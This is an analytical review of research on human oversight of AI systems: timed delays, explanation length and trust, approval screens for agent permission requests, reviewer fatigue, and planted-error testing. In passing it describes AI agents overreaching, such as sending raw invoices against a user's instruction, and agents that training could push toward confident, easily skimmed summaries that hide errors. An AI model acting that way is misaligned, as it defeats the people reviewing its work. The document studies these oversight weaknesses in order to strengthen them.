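(1 − p)ΔR > pΔA, or p < ΔR / (ΔR + ΔA).

The invented overseer from the start of this report became more careful, correcting 20 percentage points more of the wrong outputs and accepting 3 points fewer of the right ones. That change raises total accuracy only on outputs that the system gets right less than 87% of the time. In the meal experiment, forcing people to think led them to correct 19 points more of the AI's wrong answers and seems to have led them to accept about 5 points fewer of its right ones, so the threshold was about 79%. The AI was right on 75% of the meals, just below that threshold, which explains why total accuracy barely changed.

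Suppose the invented system, which is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs, marks 200 of the 1,000 as uncertain, and 60 of its 100 errors are among those 200. It is then right on 70% of the uncertain outputs and 95% of the rest. The table shows what happens if a 30-second delay has the same effect on the overseer in both groups.

| | Delay all 1,000 | Delay the 200 uncertain outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors corrected | 20 | 12 |
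| Extra right outputs rejected | 27 | 4 |
| Change in correct results | −7 | +8 |
| Time spent waiting | 8.3 hours | 1.7 hours |

Delaying only the uncertain outputs turns a loss into a gain, but the organisation could gain much more by changing which outputs the overseer reviews. With the selective delay, the overseer and system together get 893 outputs right, fewer than the 900 the system gets right alone. If the overseer reviewed only the uncertain outputs and the organisation accepted the rest automatically, they would get 911 right without a delay and 919 with one.

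But automatic acceptance would let through all 40 errors the system was confident about. An organisation might refuse to accept outputs automatically where a single missed error could kill someone. A selective delay can also weaken the review of these errors if overseers learn to treat no delay as a sign of safety. If their recovery rate on the 40 confident errors fell from 30% to 10%, they would correct eight fewer, which would cancel the gain in the table. The signal would be useful only to the extent that the system's uncertainty predicted its mistakes, and an organisation should measure this before relying on the signal.

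A delay is most justified when an output is doubtful and the overseer would otherwise have to judge it in a few seconds. This fits the evidence-accumulation model, in which extra time helps most when people have had very little. For the delay to help, the overseer must be able to examine the evidence during it and know enough to recognise the mistake. They also need accurate information about how often the system fails, or they may form the right view and then abandon it, as the physicians did. A pause that only disables the approval button on every output of an accurate system is unlikely to help.

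A pause before an action takes effect can help even if it doesn't improve the overseer's thinking, because someone can still cancel the action. But someone has to notice any mistake before the pause ends.

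## Do longer explanations add mental effort without catching more errors?

A delay helps most when the overseer has evidence to examine. A longer explanation seems to supply more evidence, but reading it takes effort and may draw attention away from the output itself. Its length may also reassure people without making them work any harder. Both problems let errors go uncaught. Giving readers less to hold in mind can help with overload, but readers who feel reassured need a reason to look more closely.

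### What mental effort is and how researchers measure it

In the 1980s, the educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory to explain why students can work hard at problems and learn little from them. The theory starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) put the limit at about four items when people cannot rehearse them.

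Sweller distinguished the effort a task requires from the effort its presentation adds. A clinician checking a possible bleed has to consider the scan together with the patient's age, injury and medication, however the software displays them. If the explanation refers to "region 4" and the labels are on another screen, the clinician also has to remember which region that is. Experience reduces the effort because an expert can treat a familiar pattern as a single item.

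A long explanation may take less mental effort than a short one. For example, a hundred words that a reader can check one sentence at a time may be easier than a short rule with five conditions that only make sense together.

Researchers usually measure load in one of three ways:

- Ratings. People say how difficult the task was, often on a scale of five or seven points.
- Response time. Harder tasks tend to take longer.
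- A second task. While doing the main task, people also press a key whenever they hear a tone, for instance. Slow reactions suggest that the main task leaves them little spare attention.

These measures can disagree. A long text takes longer to read even if every sentence is easy. Someone who finds an explanation too hard and gives up will answer quickly, may report little effort and will react promptly to the tone. Low effort is therefore not a good sign in itself, since the overseers who work hardest may catch the most errors. Body-worn sensors and eye trackers avoid some of these problems. Conklin and colleagues report that these devices can estimate load with better than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but consider them impractical for the submarine crews they have in mind.

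### Seeing how a model works

Before language models could write explanations, researchers often tested transparency by showing people a model's formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments where 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the model badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could have worked out why the price was too high, yet in the first experiment they stayed closer to it than people who saw only the prediction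 (p = .003). A repeat of the experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a detectable difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people, so that they failed to notice the strange layout unless they had already studied the apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing half the participants a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people again did worse if they saw the formula, but with it there was no significant difference.

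The experiments give good evidence that a visible formula can make people worse at correcting a large mistake. They give weaker evidence that overload was the reason, because the researchers did not measure effort. The fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, whose formula should fit comfortably in working memory. The eight-fact formula gave people far more to take in, but it did not seem to make the mistakes much harder to correct than the two-fact one did. The warning told people exactly where to look, so it could have worked whatever had caused them to miss the problem. Judging by the published test statistics, the warning clearly narrowed the gap for one of the two unusual apartments in the fourth experiment, but the narrowing for the other could be due to chance.

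Persuasion could also explain the result, since an inflated price may look justified when the formula shows how each bathroom contributes to it. In the first experiment, but not the second, people were slightly more confident in the visible two-fact model than in the hidden eight-fact one.

The better evidence for overload comes from the ordinary apartments. In both of the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula made larger errors than the other groups that had a model. They were also worse at predicting the model's output, although they could see its whole formula. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

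### Rules that take longer to follow

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the size of explanations in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They note that a larger explanation could overload people, but could also make them think more carefully.

Participants read rules that supposedly described how a machine chose meals or medicines for aliens, a setting in which nobody had prior knowledge. For example, a rule might be that an alien who is calm on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. Participants then worked out what the machine would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or decided whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the answer. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often terms recurred, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the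 reader had to work out before applying a rule.

The figures in the table are the published estimates multiplied by the range the researchers tested. Difficulty is rated from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest).

| Change to the explanation | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines | Rise in rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines instead of 2 | 8 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.4 |
| 5 items per recommendation instead of 2 | 5 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.3 |
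| 5 new concepts instead of 1 | 24 seconds | 24 seconds | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Terms that appear 5 times instead of 2 | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.2 |

Adding new concepts to an explanation slowed readers far more than adding lines. Cognitive load theory would predict this, since a reader has to hold each concept in mind to use it but can skip a line that doesn't apply. The effect of repeated terms on time could be due to chance. The effects of length on time were statistically clear in only one setting, given as meals in the paper's text but as medicines in its table.

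None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reported slightly lower accuracy with longer explanations. Lage and colleagues think that any harm in the later experiments showed up as extra time because they had told people to put accuracy before speed. They kept only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions and did not take extremely long over any question, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules.

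This is the clearest evidence that longer explanations can add effort, since both time and ratings rose. However, the two measures may not be independent. The researchers point out that people paid a fixed fee earn less per hour when a task takes longer, and may rate it worse for that reason.

The experiments provide less evidence about catching errors. People had to decide whether a recommendation followed from the rules, but the rules themselves were never wrong. An overseer also has to judge whether the rules are any good. Even the simpler check took between 4 and 16 seconds longer than working out a recommendation from the same kind of rules, so an explanation that states the system's reasoning in full can still be slow to check.

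### Longer answers that people trust more

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest test of explanation length with language models. In the main test, 179 people each saw an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice, in subjects such as physics, or short trivia.

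Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Every answer also stated how sure the AI was, in words such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers varied length and stated certainty separately, which gave nine kinds of answer.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person would rate a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one, which is 50% for someone guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no difference between the two.

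Both figures may be unusually low because the stated certainty was unrelated to how likely the answer was to be right. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was about 59 or 60%. The participants also knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the AI's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Longer explanations might help people who know enough to spot a mistake, as written reasons did with the law-school logic questions, where readers had all the facts.

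Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people treated length as a sign of quality without thinking much about the content. If so, the long explanations may have added little effort. The experiment did not measure effort, so it supports only the claim that length raises confidence. The preference for length may also reinforce itself, because developers train language models partly on people's choices between answers. People tend to choose longer answers, so the models learn to write more.

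Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied how much evidence an AI's responses contained and how confident they sounded. The 304 participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, each before and after seeing an AI's response. A brief response gave one fact and one source, with at most one statistic. A detailed response gave at least two of each.

Detailed responses multiplied the odds that a person would switch to the AI's side by about 2.4, which would raise a hypothetical switching rate of 30% to about 50%. They also moved people's beliefs about four points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. A neutral tone persuaded people to switch more often than a hesitant one, but an emphatic tone did not.

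The AI was always right about the factual claims, so this persuasion raised the share of correct judgments from 63% to 80%. The experiment therefore can't show whether detail would help people reject a false answer or make them believe it. After each response, people had to say which side the AI had taken, and they got this wrong 362 times with detailed responses and 350 times with brief ones. These similar counts suggest, indirectly, that the extra facts did not make the responses much harder to follow.

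### When an explanation makes the task feel easier

Showing more information can also leave mental effort unchanged or reduce it. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications and rate the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's prediction, confidence, and general accuracy. Four more groups also saw an explanation: similar past applicants, the weight of each factor, a rule, or a counterfactual, which shows how an application would have to change for the AI to decide differently.

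Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups at the researchers' strict threshold. People rated decisions about 0.4 points easier when the AI stated high confidence, a clearer effect on effort than any explanation had. They also followed the AI more often in those cases, so the decisions may have felt easier partly because people thought less about them.

The similar applicants and the counterfactuals looked almost the same on screen. Each added three rows of data, with the differences from the current application highlighted. The similar applicants had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or difficulty. Compared with the baseline group, counterfactuals made decisions feel about half a point easier when the AI was right than when it was wrong. This difference came from the content of the rows, since the amount and layout of information were nearly constant.

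The published coefficients also suggest that counterfactuals improved accuracy mainly on applications the AI got wrong, and hardly changed it on the rest. That would be what an overseer needs, but Cau and Spano found these effects in an exploratory analysis, and each person saw only three wrong predictions. People also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than factor weights. Difficulty understanding an explanation is evidently different from difficulty making a decision, so a designer who asked about only one could draw the wrong conclusion about load.

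In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six aids for choosing meals for people with diabetes. Eighteen people used each aid. The aids included written explanations, highlighted images, the AI's confidence and questions that prompted people to reflect. They calculated an "information load" for each aid. The questions had the highest load (1.97), while the AI's confidence and a chart of past performance had the lowest (both 0.60). The researchers argue that people do best with a manageable load and a clear account of the AI's reasoning.

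The results do not establish that longer explanations add mental effort without catching more errors. The load index describes the aids, not how hard people worked, and the groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire that covered consistency and mental load (p = .263). The results section reports that the highlighted images improved accuracy, even though they had the second-highest calculated load. The abstract instead credits written explanations and the performance chart. Only the AI's confidence is credited in both places. Because the groups were small and these reports conflict, the study can't settle whether more demanding explanations reduce accuracy.

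### Length, relevance and the number of claims

A longer explanation usually contains more claims, and each claim is both a place where an error might show and something else to check. A simple model can separate the two effects. Suppose that an explanation makes n separate claims, and that for a share v of wrong outputs, exactly one of those claims is visibly false. A reader who checks m claims at random, and always recognises a false one, catches this share of the errors:

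catch rate = v × m/n, where m is at most n.

If a brief explanation makes three claims that expose 40% of errors, and a full one makes 12 claims that expose 90%, a reader with time to check three claims would catch 40% of errors with the brief explanation but only 22.5% with the full one. A reader who can check six would catch 45% with the full explanation and still 40% with the brief one. In this example, the full explanation is better only for readers who can check at least half of its claims.

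These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why length alone is a poor guide. Adding relevant claims raises both v and n. Padding raises neither, but it slows the reader and may make the answer more convincing. True facts that are irrelevant to the decision raise only n, so they use up checks that could have exposed the fault.

Layout affects m, the number of claims a reader gets through in the time available. Lage and colleagues found that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when each new concept was defined on its own line than when the conditions were left inside the rules, perhaps because they had to look back and forth. The researchers had expected the separate definitions to help, because they made the rules shorter. In the maze experiments, highlighting a path worked much better than describing the same path in words.

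Experiments that vary the length of an explanation usually change other things too. The detailed responses in the study by Wu and colleagues had more words, facts, sources and statistics, and any of these could explain why they were persuasive. A cleaner experiment would compare a short explanation with two longer ones of equal length, one that pads the same claims and one that adds new claims. If padding raised acceptance as much as new claims did, people would be responding to length itself.

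### Short summaries with detail on request

One compromise is to show a short summary and let people open the rest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them, but they did not test this. Conklin and colleagues propose a version for submarine crews who monitor cyber-security alerts. Software would estimate how busy the crew is from signals such as the vessel's depth and the number of nearby ships. Crew members would review more of the AI's reasoning themselves in quiet periods and see only the most dangerous cases, with a single step highlighted in each, when they are busy.

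That proposal has no experimental results yet. In the model above, highlighting the right step would let someone who checks one claim in 12 catch every visible error. But the software has to identify the doubtful step, and it will not flag a mistake it made with high confidence. Conklin and colleagues recognise a related danger, that crews may approve whatever the system selects for them, so they propose recording every case the software handles alone and regularly requiring people to review some cases in full.

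The summary can be very short if it contains the right information. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their results using only the answers whose stated certainty roughly matched the model's internal confidence. People who read these answers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read the models' ordinary explanations. A phrase such as "I am not sure" can evidently help more than a paragraph of reasons if it accurately reflects the model's confidence. It did not help people find the right answer themselves, because they still lacked the knowledge.

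Showing detail only on request also relies on people asking for it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people given written reasons opened less of the evidence but judged the verdicts about equally well. Relying on a summary could still be risky when a rare error shows up only in the documents. A designer could reduce this risk by showing the detail automatically when the system is uncertain or the case is unusual, much as the red warning flagged the unusual apartments.

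### Longer explanations with more time to read them

The effect of a pause probably depends on the length of the explanation. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, the longest explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues would take about 29 seconds to read once, and the short ones no more than nine. A 30-second pause would therefore leave about 20 seconds to check a short explanation but almost none to check one of the longest.

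The experiments above don't test this combination. Steyvers and colleagues varied length together with stated certainty, and Wu and colleagues varied detail together with tone, but neither varied how long people had to wait. The nearest comparison is between the apartment experiments, where showing people the formula no longer did harm when they estimated the prices first. This suggests that looking at the case before seeing the explanation can keep people from being distracted by it. But the third experiment also had a shorter training phase and no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, so the order of events may not explain the difference.

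Researchers could test this directly by giving some people a short explanation and others a long one, and making half of each group wait before they can accept the output. If people miss errors in long explanations because they run out of time, the wait should raise the recovery rate more for the long version. If length merely reassures them, the wait should make little difference to the rate, or even lower it by giving them more time to absorb a persuasive argument. If they have too much to hold in mind, the wait should help only if the text stays on the screen, so they can work through it piece by piece.

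Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose a wait raised the recovery rate by 10 percentage points with short explanations and 20 with long ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 800 judgments of wrong outputs in each of the four groups. If each person judged four wrong outputs, that would take about 800 people, and more if one person's judgments tended to resemble each other. The researchers would also need to record ratings, response times and performance on a second task to tell whether the long explanations had tired people or only impressed them.

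## Can a single human reviewer be relied on at all?

Explanations and delays both leave the final check to one person. Some researchers think this person will still miss too many errors, and that nobody should deploy a system whose safety depends on that check. They can accept that an explanation helps people solve mazes, or that a pause helps someone who would otherwise have two seconds to decide, but neither result shows that a caseworker or programmer will catch enough errors over months of ordinary work.

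### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green's argument against relying on these policies has three steps.

Human oversight policies assume that people can tell an algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones, and Green finds that people mostly can't. London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode risk assessment tools, but typically to detain defendants the tools had recommended releasing.

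Green then argues that the usual remedies don't supply the missing ability. Under policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers should understand the algorithm, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Judges already have that authority. Green cites the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that explanations and visible formulas don't help people find mistakes. Earlier research had found that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

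Finally, ineffective review makes a flawed system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool that may not change any sentence can't improve one either. Reviewers can also be blamed for the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

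The claim about remedies is the weakest part of the argument. Green says judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. This is plausible for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, because nothing in the file can settle it, but false for a maze or for a claim the reader can compare with a document. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and calls it an open question how much training and forcing functions could improve review. Some later evidence supports Green, though, such as the physicians who judged heart sounds correctly and then deferred to a failing AI.

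The claim about false security holds even if reviewers are fairly good, because it is about officials approving a system based on a check that nobody has tested. Green adds that even perfect review would not help when people object to the use itself. For example, a reviewer who removed every false match from a facial recognition system would only make it more effective for surveillance.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a report that answers two questions:

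- Should an algorithm have any part in this decision? Some uses would be forbidden outright. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests.
- Can people oversee it? Developers would test the combination of person and algorithm in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency could go ahead only if the evidence showed that people could do the job, and it would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

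The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. Individual reviewers could still have a role, but an agency could no longer cite them as a safeguard without evidence that includes separate agreement and recovery rates.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which governs the oversight of high-risk systems, is the best-known legal duty of this kind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the Act as requiring overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system does, and to stay alert to automation bias.

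The article mostly requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that an overseer can do all this. For automation bias, it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency. Awareness may not help much, since the students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its false instructions.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret an output correctly, and it mentions interpretation tools, but it doesn't require a written explanation of each output. A separate article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, which may reach them long after the overseer has decided. Under Article 14, overseers must have a stop button or something similar, but they don't have to pause or spend a minimum time on a decision. An employer who allowed ten seconds per case might still breach the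 general requirement that oversight be effective, but regulators and courts would have to decide how much time is enough. The article also doesn't set a recovery rate that overseers must reach.

Under the text adopted in 2024, a single reviewer is not enough when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most harm.

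These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the date for systems built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. A tool that reads head scans would normally count as a medical device and so belong to this later group.

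### Programmers who missed silent defects

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows that a reviewer can fall far short without noticing. Its 36 participants each did two rounds of three short Python tasks. In each round, the coding agent produced one correct program, one visible failure and one silent defect. The silent defects passed an automatic check. Participants had read that this check covered only basic functions.

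In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at four or five out of five.

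| Stage reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| All with usable results | 71 |
| Person did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Person examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Person produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Person recognised the defect | 30 |
| Person fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was doing a check that wasn't relevant to the task. These people needed to know what to check. Just telling them to check would have achieved little, because nearly all of them already did.

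Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that failures renew people's attention only briefly. The evidence for this is thin, since only six people had the correct program in between. Overall, participants fixed about two in five silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after them in the round. The immediate effect of a failure may therefore be small, and the one-in-11 result may have much to do with which six people were in that group.

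Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference does not show that a compulsory wait would have helped. Some of the extra time must have come after the discovery, because anyone who finds a defect has to correct the code and test it again. People who suspect a particular fault also have a reason to keep looking, while someone with no idea what to test could spend another five minutes rerunning the same example. Testing whether a compulsory wait helps would require an experiment that assigns people different minimum times.

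Skill and feedback look more promising. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. After the first round, everyone saw how their programs had performed in broader tests. In the second round, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although they didn't do extra checks any more often. Because everyone got feedback, the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

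### Whether reviewing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent produces plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can read them, so approving its actions becomes routine. The person supervising it also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. Their argument extends Bainbridge's point about chemical plants and cockpits to software that its own users have to supervise.

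Companies may train agents partly on whether users approve their work, which would add a danger that Bainbridge did not face. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, making errors even harder to catch.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while a plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that both are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because people need judgment to use an explanation and no display can make up for an exhausting shift. Their proposals include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and keeping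 the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence it cites concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems, and some of it is self-reported. The programming experiment gives the argument little support, since people who often delegated work to AI agents did no worse at fixing silent defects. But the experiment lasted a single session, and skill might fade over months or years. Researchers could test this by repeatedly measuring the same reviewers' recovery rates and comparing them with those of people who continue to do the work themselves.

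*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and called it "boring" and "like a chore". They couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The university used the comments to change the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish their quality first.

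After two months, the researchers added features to the software. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to review and sharing interesting ones with each other, but remained unsure whether their work mattered. They had little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and this seems to have weakened their motivation. Neither a clearer explanation nor more time would have addressed that.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, and could hardly have done so without a standard for what counted as an error. The same difficulty arises outside teaching. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who rated the risk of 125 actions by AI agents agreed only moderately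 (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Colleagues may therefore disagree about whether an overseer is careless.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask for permission before doing something consequential. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied permission requests that look harmless by themselves. For instance, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so a reviewer can spot the problem only if they know what went into the file.

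Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens. The third and fourth screens contained the same facts, but the fourth combined them to state what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoices.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests rejected | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
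| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the difference from showing the log runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People who saw the consequence also decided faster than those with the log, so extra time can't explain their better result. Hossain and colleagues did not vary how long people had to wait, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pause would help.

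Half of these requests were unsafe, a far higher share than most users would see. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, then out of 10,000 requests, users with the consequence screen would approve 31 fewer unsafe ones than users with the short description, but would refuse about 580 more safe ones. The consequence screen would then be worthwhile if an unsafe approval did more than about 19 times the harm of a needless refusal. That seems likely when the approval would leak financial records, but not when it would only misname a file.

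*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which one-by-one review was unreliable. People asked to approve an AI agent's actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 that overreached (40%). Among the first 94 participants, those who instead wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 10 to 40 points).

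Participants in short experiments haven't had time to tire of approving requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a central weakness of asking permission for each action. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Software that learns from past approvals which permissions to grant could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows, but leaves this for others to test.

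### Selecting cases and testing reviewers

Defenders of human review can accept that reviewers miss many errors and still want to keep the reviewers. A reviewer who catches 39% of defects prevents some harm, and Green's argument applies only where an organisation relies on that reviewer to catch more.

A simple calculation shows how much an organisation can count on. If it will tolerate t uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs, and reviewers have a recovery rate of R, the system itself may make at most

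t / (1 − R)

errors per 1,000. With t = 1 and the 39% recovery rate from the programming experiment, the limit is about 1.7 errors. If reviewers stopped 76% of errors, as people did with the best approval screen, it would be about four. Review at these rates can make a nearly acceptable system acceptable. It can't rescue a system that makes 50 errors per 1,000, for which reviewers would have to catch 98% of them.

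Reviewers may catch more if they see fewer cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending only some. Reviewing a selection catches more errors than reviewing everything if

s × R(selected) > R(all)

where s is the share of all errors that the selection contains. For example, suppose a reviewer catches 30% of errors when checking everything and 60% when checking only the riskiest fifth of cases. Selection is then better as long as that fifth contains more than half the errors. These numbers are invented, and the model's results come from simulated reviewers, so an organisation would have to measure both recovery rates itself.

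Selecting cases for human review also requires a warning signal. Contradictions in the record of an agent's work may provide one that doesn't depend on the system's own confidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Software that found such conflicts could send them to a person. But the annotation covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often similar conflicts in successful runs would cause false alarms.

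Adding a second reviewer helps less than the average recovery rate suggests, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. Two people working separately would be expected to catch about 94% of the billing defects and 15% of the others. If the two kinds were equally common, a second reviewer would raise the recovery rate from about 42% to 55%, compared with 66% if all defects were equally hard to catch. If either reviewer can reject an output, the pair will also reject more correct outputs than one reviewer would.

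An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some among the real outputs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls this habituation testing. Reviewers receive some proposals that contain a material mistake, and the software blocks these even if the reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss the errors a break, a change of task or retraining.

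Planted errors could also give people a reason to check. In the earlier example of a reviewer who loses 20 minutes to each missed error, checking a system that is 99% accurate was worth only about seven seconds. If planted errors raised the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 5%, and the reviewer lost as much time by missing a planted error as a real one, a check would be worth 36 seconds. That would justify the ten-second inspection that was not worthwhile before.

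A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true recovery rate from about 30% to 70%, and even with 100 planted errors, the estimate could be off by about ten points either way. The choice of errors matters as much as the number. A company that planted only mistakes like the one in the billing task would conclude that its reviewers caught three-quarters of errors, although they might miss nearly all errors of another kind. Taking planted errors from the system's own past failures would help, but it would leave out the failures that nobody noticed.

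Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. Reviewers who recognise the planted errors could catch every one and still approve outputs with real errors. If managers use the scores to rank staff, reviewers have an incentive to reject anything doubtful. A test should therefore include correct outputs that look suspicious and count how many of them reviewers reject.
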